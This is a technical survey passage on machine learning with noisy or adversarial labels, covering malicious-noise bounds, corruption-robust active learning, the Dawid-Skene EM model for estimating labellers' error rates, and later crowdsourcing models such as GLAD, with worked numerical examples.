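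For a noise rate of 3%, the floor falls from 3.1% to about 1.5%. A learner that aims for an error rate of 10% can therefore tolerate 16.7% malicious noise instead of 9.1%. Blanc also shows that random predictions lower the floor from 2η to η when the adversary can change only labels. Against nasty noise, they lower it to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows the mix of items. But no single algorithm achieves the best guarantee against both malicious noise and an adversary who changes only labels, so the organiser has to decide which to expect. With fixed rules the organiser doesn't have to decide, because the method of fewest disagreements is best in each case.

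Halving the average error may not help an email provider much. The coin-tossing filter delivers about half of the fraudulent invoices, whereas a fixed rule either blocks them all or delivers them all. Blanc points out that the coin makes a difference only because a single item accounts for so much of the data. If every item is rare, the learner can toss a coin once for each item and keep the result, which gives a fixed rule with about the same error rate. If one message made up a tenth of all mail, the provider could ask an expert to look at it, although the theory doesn't give the learner that option.

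### When the learner chooses what to ask

An active learner asks mostly about the items it is unsure of, so an adversary knows where wrong labels will have the most effect. Awasthi, Balcan and Long showed that an active learner can nevertheless withstand malicious noise when learning linear separators, which classify items by which side of a boundary they fall on. The boundary is a straight line if items have two features, and the higher-dimensional equivalent if they have more. In their version of malicious noise, the adversary can still invent items, but the learner sees each item without its label and has to request the label separately.

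Their algorithm starts with a rough boundary and improves it in stages. Each stage uses only the items in a narrow band around the current boundary. Outside the band, the boundaries still under consideration hardly differ, so labels from there would be of little use. The band contains a small share of the data, so finding a boundary that is moderately accurate inside it is enough to reduce the overall error rate by a constant factor. The algorithm then moves on to a narrower band.

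Each stage cuts the error rate by a constant factor, so the algorithm needs few stages. If each stage halves the error rate, seven are enough to reduce it from 10% to below 0.1%. The number of labels therefore grows only as a power of log(1/ε), whereas for a learner that receives labels for randomly drawn examples it grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

The narrow bands also limit how much noise the algorithm can tolerate. By the last stage, the band contains a share of the data comparable to ε. If the adversary puts all its wrong examples there, they make up a fraction of the band comparable to η/ε, so the noise rate η must stay below a constant multiple of ε. Since no learner can tolerate a rate above ε/(1 + ε), this limit is the best possible up to a constant factor.

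An adversary can also place a few false examples far on the wrong side of the boundary. Searching for the boundary with the fewest disagreements would take too long, so practical algorithms use a penalty that increases with an example's distance on the wrong side. A few extreme examples can then outweigh many ordinary ones. Awasthi and colleagues counter this by working within the band and giving outliers there less weight.

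Earlier fast algorithms tolerated less noise as the number of features grew. For items spread evenly over a ball, one of the best could handle a noise rate proportional to ε divided by the fourth root of the number of features, which is ten when there are 10,000 features. The new algorithm's noise tolerance doesn't shrink as features are added, but its guarantee requires the items to follow a fairly regular distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Real emails may not, because they include repeated templates and campaigns.

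*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) examined a different weakness, in learners that see items one at a time and decide on the spot whether to request a label. A standard algorithm for this task keeps a list of classifiers that might be the best. It requests a label only when they disagree about the item, and from time to time it removes those that have clearly made more mistakes than the rest.

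A burst of wrong labels at the start can make the best classifier appear to err so often that the algorithm removes it. The algorithm then requests labels only where the remaining classifiers disagree, so it may never request the ones that would reveal the mistake, even if every later label is correct. A learner that receives all the labels would recover, because the early errors would become a smaller and smaller share of the total.

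Chen and colleagues first made the algorithm slower to remove classifiers. This is enough if corruption never exceeds one eighth of the items when the algorithm updates its list. For the general case, they designed an algorithm that never removes a classifier permanently. It estimates how much worse each classifier is than the best one, and uses these estimates to set the probability of requesting a label for each item. A classifier with a poor record can therefore still influence some label requests, and can recover.

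The guarantee depends on the total amount of corruption, C, in a stream of n items. The final classifier's error rate exceeds the best possible by at most about ε + C/n, and the algorithm needs roughly C extra labels. If C is 500 in a stream of 100,000 items, corruption adds about half a percentage point to this bound. The algorithm doesn't need to know C in advance, but it would be too slow for many practical families of classifiers because it compares every pair of classifiers in the family.

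The definition of C also makes the guarantee much weaker against a labeller who targets one kind of item. In each round, the adversary decides how it would label every possible item before it knows which one will arrive, and C increases by the largest change the adversary makes to any item's label probability. A labeller who would mark any message from a certain fraud campaign as legitimate, but is otherwise honest, therefore adds 1 to C in every round, even when an ordinary newsletter arrives. After 1,000 messages, C is 1,000, although only 30 labels are wrong. C/n is then 1, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

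### A stream without names

All of these models treat the data as a single stream of anonymous examples. This suits errors caused by faulty transmission equipment, but an organiser who hires labellers usually knows which answers came from the same person.

That knowledge can be enough for the learner to work out which of the two rules is right. Suppose eleven labellers, one of them the adversary, each supply 100 of the 1,100 examples in the invoice problem. If the invoice is really spam, each of the ten honest labellers supplies about 90 newsletters and ten invoices labelled spam, while the adversary supplies 100 invoices labelled legitimate. Without names, the learner sees 100 spam labels and 100 legitimate labels for the invoice, but with names it sees that ten labellers call the invoice spam and only one calls it legitimate. If the invoice is really legitimate, ten call it legitimate and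 one calls it spam. As long as most of the labellers are honest, the learner can therefore identify the right rule at a noise rate where Kearns and Li proved that it couldn't do so from anonymous data.

Names are less useful if one person controls many accounts, as the webmail spammers did, and the organiser can't tell from a name who is honest. To find that out, the organiser has to compare each labeller's answers with everyone else's, usually without knowing which answers are correct.

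## A separate accuracy for each labeller when the truth is unknown, 1979 to 2010

Long before websites sold labelling work, medical statisticians had to judge labellers without knowing the correct labels. When several clinicians record the same patient's condition, they often disagree, and the true condition may never be known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates from the records alone.

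Their example concerns 45 patients awaiting surgery. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each patient and rated the patient's health on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart, giving seven ratings per patient and 315 in all. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe these data and fit a modern version of the model to them.

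A single accuracy figure would describe an anaesthetist poorly, because it would not distinguish ratings that are one point off from ratings that are three points off. The Dawid-Skene model therefore gives each labeller a confusion matrix, with a row for each true category and a column for each possible answer. In Pullin and colleagues' fit, the first row for the anaesthetist who rated every patient three times is 86%, 10%, 2% and 2%. These are the chances that this anaesthetist gives a patient whose true category is 1 a rating of 1, 2, 3 or 4, respectively.

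With two categories, two numbers describe the whole matrix. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the labeller marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items marked negative. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to five dentists' judgements of whether teeth in X-rays were decayed. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy, and the fifth dentist alone called another 789 decayed. According to the model, the other four were very good at recognising healthy teeth and less good at spotting decay, while the fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognising healthy teeth.

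### The likelihood

The model treats the answers as the result of two random steps. Chance assigns each item a true category, which is category k with probability πₖ. Each labeller then draws an answer from row k of their own confusion matrix, independently of the other labellers. If θⱼ(k, y) is the probability that labeller j answers y when the truth is k, the probability of the answers y₁, y₂, …, y_J to one item is

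Σₖ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … × θ_J(k, y_J).

The formula sums over every category because the true one is unknown. Multiplying the results for all the items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole set of answers under the model. According to the manual for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, Dawid and Skene derived the same formula. Their method searches for the category frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize the likelihood.

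If we knew the true categories, we could estimate each labeller's confusion matrix by counting how often they gave each answer for each category. If we knew the confusion matrices instead, we could work out the probability of each category for every item. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which category 1 makes up 20% of items, category 2 makes up 80%, and three labellers answer 1, 1 and 2 for an item.

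| Labeller | Answer | Chance of this answer if the truth is 1 | Chance of this answer if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 75% | 40% |
| B | 1 | 65% | 30% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 80% |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 0.0768/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 89%, although most of the labellers chose category 1. A and B's answers together are about four times as likely if the truth is 1, but C's answer is eight times as likely if the truth is 2, and category 2 was four times as common to begin with.

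### Guessing the labels, then the accuracies

In practice we know neither the true categories nor the confusion matrices. Dawid and Skene estimated both with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which goes back and forth between them:

1. Guess each item's category from the votes.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate every labeller's confusion matrix and the frequency of each category by counting.
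3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each category for every item, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the guesses are probabilities, so the counts include fractions. An item with an 80% chance of being in category 1 counts as 0.8 of an item in that category and 0.2 of an item in the other categories.

Dempster, Laird and Rubin had presented the general method in 1976, in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, and proved that no round lowers the likelihood. Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure" way of finding the estimates. The method may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points.

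### Accuracy as a voting weight

In the one-coin model, the simplest version, each labeller is right with one fixed probability p, whatever the item. Suppose there are two equally common labels, 1 and 0, so the odds on an item start at one to one. If a labeller with accuracy p answers 1, the odds in favour of 1 are multiplied by p/(1 − p), and if the labeller answers 0, they are divided by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

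log-odds in favour of 1 = (sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) for labellers who answered 1) − (the same sum for labellers who answered 0).

This is a weighted vote in which a labeller with accuracy p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.41 at 60%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the weight, more than raising it from 50% to 66%, because the number of errors halves.

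In the earlier example, two novices who are each wrong 40% of the time outvoted an expert who is wrong 3% of the time. In a weighted vote, the expert's weight is 3.48 and the two novices' combined weight is 0.81, so the result always follows the expert. Nine novices would have to agree to overrule the expert.

### One round by hand

Suppose labellers A, B and C answer six questions, and nobody knows the correct answers. We take the majority answer to each question as the first guess and still assume that both labels are equally common.

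| Item | A | B | C | Majority | Probability of label 1 after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 93% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |

A and B each match the majority on five of the six items, so each has an estimated accuracy of 5/6 and a weight of ln 5, or 1.61. C matches it on four, so it has an estimated accuracy of 4/6 and a weight of ln 2, or 0.69.

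On item 2, A and B answer 1 and C answers 0. The log-odds are 1.61 + 1.61 − 0.69 = 2.53, which is odds of 12.5 to 1, or a probability of 93%. On item 3, A and B disagree and their weights cancel, leaving C's 0.69, which is odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. Item 6 gives the same result with A and B's answers swapped. All three items had a two-to-one vote, but the model now assigns the majority answer a much higher probability on item 2 than on items 3 and 6.

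The second round uses these probabilities to update the accuracies. A and B fall to 80% and C to 57%. C falls to 54% in the third round and eventually to 50%, which gives it a weight of zero. A and B settle at 79%. Items 3 and 6 end up equally likely to have either label.

C's original score of 4/6 was too high, because C had helped to choose the answers we marked it against. Two of its four correct answers were on items 3 and 6, where A and B disagreed and C cast the deciding vote. C agreed with each of A and B on only three of the six items, as we would expect if C had tossed a coin.

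### Where the anaesthetists' estimates are weak

When Pullin and colleagues fitted the model, it estimated that most of the anaesthetists' errors were off by one category. For 40 of the 45 patients, it gave a single category a probability close to 1. One of the other five had a 60% chance of belonging in category 2 and a 40% chance of category 1.

The 315 ratings are a small sample for this model. A confusion matrix for four categories contains 12 independent numbers, so the model has to estimate 60 for the five anaesthetists and three more for the category frequencies. Category 4 is the most likely category for only one of the 45 patients, so the last row of most of the matrices depends on about one rating.

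With so few ratings, an anaesthetist can easily make no apparent errors in a category. EM then estimates the chance of an error there as exactly zero. Pullin and colleagues point out that this happened in Dawid and Skene's own results. In a weighted vote, an accuracy of 100% would give a labeller infinite weight, so one labeller with a short run of good luck could overrule everyone else.

Pullin and colleagues deal with this by adding the equivalent of eight imaginary answers to each row, 60% of them correct. If exactly one patient were known to belong in category 4, and an anaesthetist had rated that patient once, correctly, the estimated accuracy would be (1 + 4.8)/(1 + 8), or 64%, instead of 100%. They also average over all plausible error rates, whereas EM uses only the most likely set and so tends to be overconfident about the patients' categories as well.

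### Why agreement reveals accuracy

We can measure labellers' accuracy without knowing any correct answers because, if labellers make their errors independently, accurate ones agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

In the one-coin model, two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their agreement rate is a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which we can rearrange as

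2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

With a third labeller there are three such equations, one for each pair, and three unknown accuracies. Solving them for the first labeller gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first labeller agrees with the second on 74% of items and with the third on 58%, while the second and third agree on 56%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16/0.12, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the first labeller is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second labeller and 60% for the third.

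Estimating these figures reliably takes a lot of data if one of the labellers is poor. With only 100 items, chance would move the 56% agreement rate up or down by about five percentage points. At 51%, the right-hand side would be 0.48 × 0.16/0.02, or 3.84, which would require an accuracy above 100%.

The formula also fails on the six items above, because it divides zero by zero. C's answers carry no information, so the only evidence about A's and B's accuracies is that they agree on 4 of the 6 items. Both could be right 79% of the time, but A could equally well always be right and B be right two thirds of the time. EM estimated the same accuracy for both only because it gave them the same starting values.

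In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) work out how many labellers are needed to estimate a separate sensitivity and specificity for each. With R labellers there are 2R + 1 unknowns, including the share of positive items. The 2ᴿ possible patterns of answers give 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies, because the frequencies sum to 1. At least three labellers are needed, since two give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, while three give seven for seven.

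Walter and Irwig apply the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists checked each X-ray for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The last column of the table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule with Walter and Irwig's estimates of the error rates.

| Radiologists who reported thickening | Men | Probability that the man has it |
|---|---|---|
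| All three | 34 | over 99% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 95% |
| Only 1 | 23 | 27% |
| Only 3 | 21 | 27% |
| Only 2 | 59 | 6% |
| None | 1,513 | 0.1% |

Radiologist 2 wrongly reported thickening in 3.5% of healthy men, compared with about 1% for the other two, so a report from radiologist 2 alone is weak evidence. But a lone report from either of the others leaves a real chance that the man has thickening, which a majority vote would ignore. The model estimates that about 91 men have thickening, compared with 76 by majority vote.

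Judging the radiologists by their majority vote also makes them look better than they probably are, because it leaves out the cases that two or all three of them missed. By that standard, radiologist 1 missed 14.5% of cases, but the model's estimate is 23.5%. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, because so few of the men had the disease.

### The mirror-image solution

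The formula for agreement gives the square of 2p − 1, so we can't use it to find whether 2p − 1 is positive or negative. Labellers who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time agree exactly as often as labellers who are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. In the second case, every answer that the model marks as correct is wrong, and we can't tell which case is true, however much data we collect.

The X-ray model has the same problem. In its mirror image, 94.6% of the men have thickened linings, and radiologist 1 notices only 1.1% of these cases but wrongly reports thickening in 76.5% of healthy men. These values are absurd, but they give every row of the table exactly the same probability as Walter and Irwig's solution does.

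In *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) point out that the number of equivalent solutions grows with the number of categories, because we can rename the categories in any order. There are 24 ways to order four categories, so the anaesthetists' ratings have 24 solutions with the same likelihood. We can exclude the wrong ones by assuming labellers do better than chance. For two categories, this means a labeller's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 100%. For more categories, one condition Swartz and colleagues propose is that the right answer must always be more likely than any particular wrong one.

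This needn't be true of every labeller. If we know that one labeller in the one-coin model does better than chance, then anyone who agrees with that labeller on more than half of the items does too, and anyone who agrees on fewer than half does worse than chance. EM usually starts from the majority vote instead and tends to find the solution closest to it. If most of the labellers are worse than chance, it will probably find the mirror image. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't separate truth from lies when too many labellers deliberately give wrong answers.

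### When errors are not independent

The method depends on the labellers making errors independently, given the true category. Suppose two novices copy each other's answers and are each right 60% of the time, while an expert works alone and is right 90% of the time. The novices always agree with each other, and each agrees with the expert on 58% of items. With these rates, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for each novice and 58% for the expert.

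The model treats copied answers as evidence of accuracy, and collecting more answers from the same three people would make its estimates more precise without correcting them. Labellers who share an owner or misleading instructions could cause the same error.

From the X-ray results, Walter and Irwig conclude that radiologist 2 was either less accurate than the others or used different criteria, but add that correlated errors by radiologists 1 and 3 would also fit the data. Data from three labellers can't show which explanation is right, because the model has as many unknowns as there are frequencies to explain and can usually match them perfectly whether or not its assumptions are true. Four labellers give 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, and the six extra frequencies allow a statistical test of whether the model fits.

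The model also assumes that a labeller's error rates are the same for every item in a category. Hard items break this assumption and make the labellers' errors correlated. Some models, such as the one in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024), include the difficulty of each item.

### Volcanoes on Venus

*Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images* (Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues, 1994) applied the model to image recognition. Between 1991 and 1994, the Magellan spacecraft sent back more than 30,000 radar images of Venus, which show an estimated one million small volcanoes. Marking them all by hand would have taken a geologist about ten years. The researchers wanted a program to do it, but they had only geologists' opinions to train and test it on. Geologists disagreed with each other, and the same geologist sometimes labelled the same image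 differently on another day.

The researchers asked four geologists to sort possible volcanoes into five types according to what was visible. Type 1 sites had a clear summit pit, a slope and a matching pair of bright and dark areas. The geologists thought these had a 98% chance of being volcanoes. The chances for types 2, 3 and 4 were 80%, 60% and 50%, and type 5 meant nothing looked like a volcano. Together, the four geologists labelled four images and identified 269 possible sites.

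EM gave more weight to the two geologists who labelled cautiously than to the two who saw volcanoes more readily. It also corrected for individual habits. When geologist C called a site type 3, the site had a 67% probability of being type 2, so the label understated the chance that there was a volcano.

Smyth and colleagues then measured the accuracy of both the geologists and a detection program in two ways. The simpler way was to treat everything on a list that two geologists had drawn up together as a volcano. The other way used the probabilities from EM, so that finding a site with a 60% chance of being a volcano counted as 0.6 of a detection and 0.4 of a false alarm. They scored each geologist against probabilities based on the other three, so that the geologist's own labels didn't affect those probabilities.

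Both the geologists and the program did worse on the probabilistic measure. At low false-alarm rates, the program's results fell further than the geologists', so the simpler measure had made the program look closer to human performance than it was.

### Learning the classifier at the same time

Smyth's group inferred the labels from the geologists' answers alone. Raykar and colleagues also used the content of their images. If three radiologists disagree about a spot, it helps to know whether the spot resembles others that nearly everyone has called malignant. Raykar's method estimates the labels, the radiologists' error rates and the classifier together.

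The method uses the same back-and-forth procedure, with the classifier's prediction for each item in place of the overall frequency of the category. One step combines the prediction with the radiologists' answers to get μ, the probability that the spot is malignant. The other updates the radiologists' sensitivities and specificities and trains the classifier on the values of μ. Because μ replaces the label in logistic regression, a wrong answer changes the classifier's weights less. If the classifier gives a malignant spot a probability of 0.9 and the other answers keep μ at 0.7 despite one wrong answer, the change in the wrong direction is proportional to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, instead of the 0.9 that a label of 0 (benign) would produce.

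For a classifier that accepts only definite labels, the researchers suggest putting several copies of each item in the training set. A spot with μ = 0.8 can have ten copies, eight labelled malignant and two labelled benign.

Each radiologist's answer again has a fixed weight, which is now ln(α/(1 − α)) + ln(β/(1 − β)), where α is the sensitivity and β the specificity. The classifier's output is added to the weighted vote like one more labeller's answer. But the classifier isn't independent of the radiologists, because it has learned from their answers. If most radiologists misread the same kind of harmless spot, the classifier will learn to misread it too, and its prediction will then seem to confirm their answers.

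Their first experiment used 2,115 suspicious regions from mammograms, 497 of them confirmed malignant by biopsy. The researchers simulated five radiologists, two experts and three novices. The better expert had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the weakest novice had 55% and 58%. By the formula above, the three novices' weights add up to 2.3, less than the weaker expert's 3.1 or the better expert's 5.1. In a majority vote, the novices would outvote the experts whenever all three novices agreed.

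The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malignant region gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The table shows the results for the classifiers and for the estimated labels. In the third row, the comparison is with a method that estimates the labels first and then trains the classifier.

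| Experiment | Alternative method | Classifier: alternative | Classifier: joint method | Labels: alternative | Labels: joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, three novices (simulated) | Majority vote | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| One expert, seven novices (simulated) | Majority vote | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.872 | 0.967 |
| Five simulated radiologists | Labels first, then classifier | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.921 | 0.972 |
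| Four real radiologists, breast MRI | Majority vote | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.937 | 0.944 |

On the mammograms, a classifier trained on the biopsy results had an AUC of 0.915, and the joint method did almost as well without them. It also did better than estimating the labels first, which suggests that the content of the images helped.

Majority voting produced much worse labels with seven novices than with three, but the classifier trained on them was about as good in both cases. The simulated radiologists made their errors at random within each category, and such errors mostly average out in training. The simulation followed the model's assumptions exactly, so it shows that the method can recover error rates when those assumptions hold, but not that they hold for real radiologists.

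The MRI experiment is a better test of this, but it included only 75 lesions and four real radiologists. The classifier improved from 0.828 to 0.879, compared with 0.909 for one trained on biopsy results, while the labels hardly improved. The radiologists had rated each lesion from 1 to 5, and the researchers also tried to recover the correct rating, counting 2 as correct for a benign lesion and 5 for a malignant one. The share of benign lesions with the correct rating rose from 59% under majority voting to 70%, and the share of malignant ones rose from 46% to 54%, a combined gain of seven lesions.

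Finally, the researchers used the answers that Snow and colleagues had bought for their task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 164 workers had each judged, on average, only about 6% of the 800 sentence pairs, so the method left the missing answers out of its products and counts. The researchers used no features of the sentences, which made their method close to Dawid and Skene's. It was more accurate than majority voting and needed fewer workers to reach the same accuracy.

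## Hard items, spammers and consistent liars, 2009 to 2017

The Dawid-Skene model treats all items in a category as equally hard, so misreading a blurred photograph counts against a labeller as much as misreading a sharp one. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced a model called GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each labeller. For items with two possible labels, it gives labeller i an ability αᵢ and item j an ease βⱼ, which is always positive:

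P(labeller i is right on item j) = 1/(1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ)).

A labeller with an ability of 1 is right 95% of the time on an item with an ease of 3, 73% with an ease of 1 and 55% with an ease of 0.2. As the ease approaches zero, even the best labeller's accuracy approaches 50%. A labeller with zero ability is right half the time on every item, and one with negative ability does worse than chance on every item.

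The log-odds that an answer is right are αᵢβⱼ, the labeller's ability times the item's ease, and this product replaces the fixed voting weight in the one-coin model. All the weights on an item contain the same βⱼ, so if the two labels are equally common, the item's ease affects how sure we are of the result but not which label wins. Difficulty matters because it changes our estimates of ability. During training, each answer adds to the gradient for the labeller's ability an amount equal to βⱼ times the gap between the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the predicted chance of being right. For a labeller with an ability of 1, an error on an item with an ease of 3 contributes −2.86, while an error on an item with an ease of 0.2 contributes only −0.11.

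Whitehill and colleagues fitted the model with EM. They assumed in advance that labellers' abilities follow a bell curve centred on 1. This assumption favours solutions in which most labellers do better than chance over the mirror-image solutions, in which most do worse.

In one simulation used to test GLAD, 50 labellers marked 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone got the easy images right. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid-Skene model and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but this must be the wrong way round, because a majority vote among 48 good labellers and two bad ones would almost never be wrong. With two good labellers and 48 bad ones, it would be wrong on roughly a tenth of the images, close to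 the reported 11.2%.

The easy images make the bad labellers in this crowd look better than they are. Bad labellers are right on 77% of all images and good ones on 97.5%, so weights based on overall accuracy are 1.21 and 3.66, and about three bad labellers can cancel out a good one. On the hard images, the correct weights are 0.16 and 2.94, so it should take about 18 bad labellers to cancel out a good one.

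The researchers also paid 20 Mechanical Turk workers to say whether the smiles in 160 photographs were Duchenne smiles, which involve the muscles around the eyes and suggest real enjoyment. Two certified experts supplied the correct answers. Using the workers' 3,572 labels, GLAD got 125 photographs right and majority voting got 115. Calling every smile non-Duchenne would have got 102 right, so the workers' answers were only modestly informative.

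### Ducks, geese and grebes

In GLAD, a labeller with positive ability is never more likely to be wrong than right, so even a hard item can't mislead a competent person. GLAD also ranks labellers in the same order on every item, so it can't describe two people who each know something the other doesn't.

*The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) describes an item by several numbers, which might stand for attributes such as the shape of a bird's beak or the length of its tail. Each labeller sees these attributes with some random distortion, weighs them up and answers yes if the total exceeds a personal threshold. If x is the item's list of attributes, w the labeller's weights, τ the threshold and σ the amount of distortion, then

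P(labeller answers yes) = Φ((w·x − τ)/σ),

where w·x is the weighted sum of the attributes and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. A skilled labeller has a small σ. The threshold captures bias, since someone who dislikes false alarms will set it high, and the weights capture what the labeller looks for. The algorithm infers all of these numbers, including the attributes of the items, from the labels alone.

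Suppose two labellers both have σ = 0.5 but their thresholds are 0 and 1. If an item's weighted sum is 0.5, the first answers yes 84% of the time and the second only 16%. If yes is correct, the second labeller is usually wrong about this item despite seeing it as clearly as the first. Asking more people with the second labeller's threshold would usually add more wrong answers.

Welinder and colleagues collected 240 photographs: 100 of ducks, 50 of Canada geese, 50 of red-necked grebes and 40 with no clearly visible bird. For each photograph, they asked 40 Mechanical Turk workers whether it contained a duck. Using their model, they found roughly three groups of workers: one separated ducks from everything else, another counted grebes as ducks, and a third counted both grebes and geese as ducks.

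The model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD. A labeller who called every grebe and goose a duck but made no other mistakes would score 58.3%. GLAD's similar score suggests that it may have treated agreement among people who shared this misconception as a sign of ability. GLAD also did worse than majority voting in simulations where labellers' biases varied widely.

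In another experiment, workers sorted pictures of artificial creatures called greebles into two classes. The researchers told some workers that height distinguished the classes and others that colour did, and the model recovered the two groups. It also identified a few "adversarial" workers, who had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and tended to give the opposite of the correct answer. The model handled them by reversing the sign of their weights.

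### Choosing whom to ask

If labellers are good at different things, an active learner should choose the labeller as well as the item. In *Active Learning from Crowds* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2011), the chance that a labeller is right depends on the item's features:

P(labeller t is right on item x) = 1/(1 + exp(−wₜ·x − γₜ)).

This has the same form as logistic regression, with separate weights wₜ and a constant γₜ for each labeller. The learner estimates these weights and constants together with the classifier. It then looks for an item near the classifier's boundary that some labeller is likely to label correctly, and sends it to that labeller.

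The researchers tested this on astronomical objects with three simulated labellers. Each was right 80% of the time on one cluster of objects and 55% of the time on the rest. After 600 rounds, the learner had mostly chosen objects near the boundary and had never asked the labeller whose cluster lay far from it. This was sensible, because by Angluin and Laird's bound it takes 36 labels that are right 55% of the time to match one that is right 80% of the time. The method also did better than random selection and majority voting on 1,000 sentences from scientific papers labelled by five people.

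Under this formula, a labeller can be almost always wrong on some items and almost always right on others, but accuracy can only rise or only fall as we move in one direction through the features. The model can therefore describe a labeller who gets worse as messages get longer, but not one who errs only on messages of medium length, unless we add a feature that singles out those messages.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, allowed the cheap labeller to be wrong anywhere, but assumed that the learner could also buy labels from a trusted expert. In their example, a medical resident labels most of the images and a physician is available at a higher price. The learner trains a second classifier, the difference classifier, to predict where the resident will disagree with the physician. The learner sends an image to the resident when this classifier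 predicts agreement, and to the physician otherwise.

If the difference classifier wrongly predicts a disagreement, the learner pays the physician for a label that the resident would have got right. If it misses a disagreement, a wrong label enters the training data, and more data from the same source won't remove the resulting bias. Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm therefore predicts as few disagreements as possible while keeping the rate of missed disagreements below a strict limit. To save labels, it trains the difference classifier only on items the main classifier can't yet label confidently, and trains a new one as that set shrinks.

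With enough data, the main classifier approaches the accuracy of the best one available. The method in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* saves money on labels when the resident is right about some of the items near the boundary and the difference classifier can identify them. If the resident is wrong about every item there, the learner asks the physician about nearly all of them, as an ordinary active learner would.

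That last condition fails if the resident's mistakes are random, because no classifier can predict them. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) drops the requirement that an available difference classifier predict the disagreements well. Its algorithm can use randomly corrupted labels without being given the weak labeller's accuracy beforehand.

If the weak labeller's answers were always the opposite of the expert's, a learner could discover this by comparing some of them with the expert's, and then reverse the rest. Zhang and Chaudhuri write that no algorithm could save labels in this case and still be sure of finding the best classifier, but this is true only if the algorithm takes the weak labeller's answers at face value.

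### Spammers and liars

In research on paid labelling, a spammer is a labeller whose answers carry no information, whether or not email is involved. The spammer might be a person who answers without looking at the items, or a program posing as one. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, make this precise. A spammer is as likely to answer "positive" when the truth is negative as when it is positive, which means that sensitivity equals 1 − specificity. They measure how far a labeller is from this with the score

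S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

The table applies it to six labellers and compares it with their accuracy when 10% of the items are positive.

| Labeller | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Usually right | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always answers "negative" | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
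| Usually wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A low score is bad, despite the name. Someone who always answers "negative" scores 0, because their answers tell us nothing about any particular item, even though 90% of them are right in this example. Someone who is always wrong scores 1, because we can recover every correct answer by reversing theirs.

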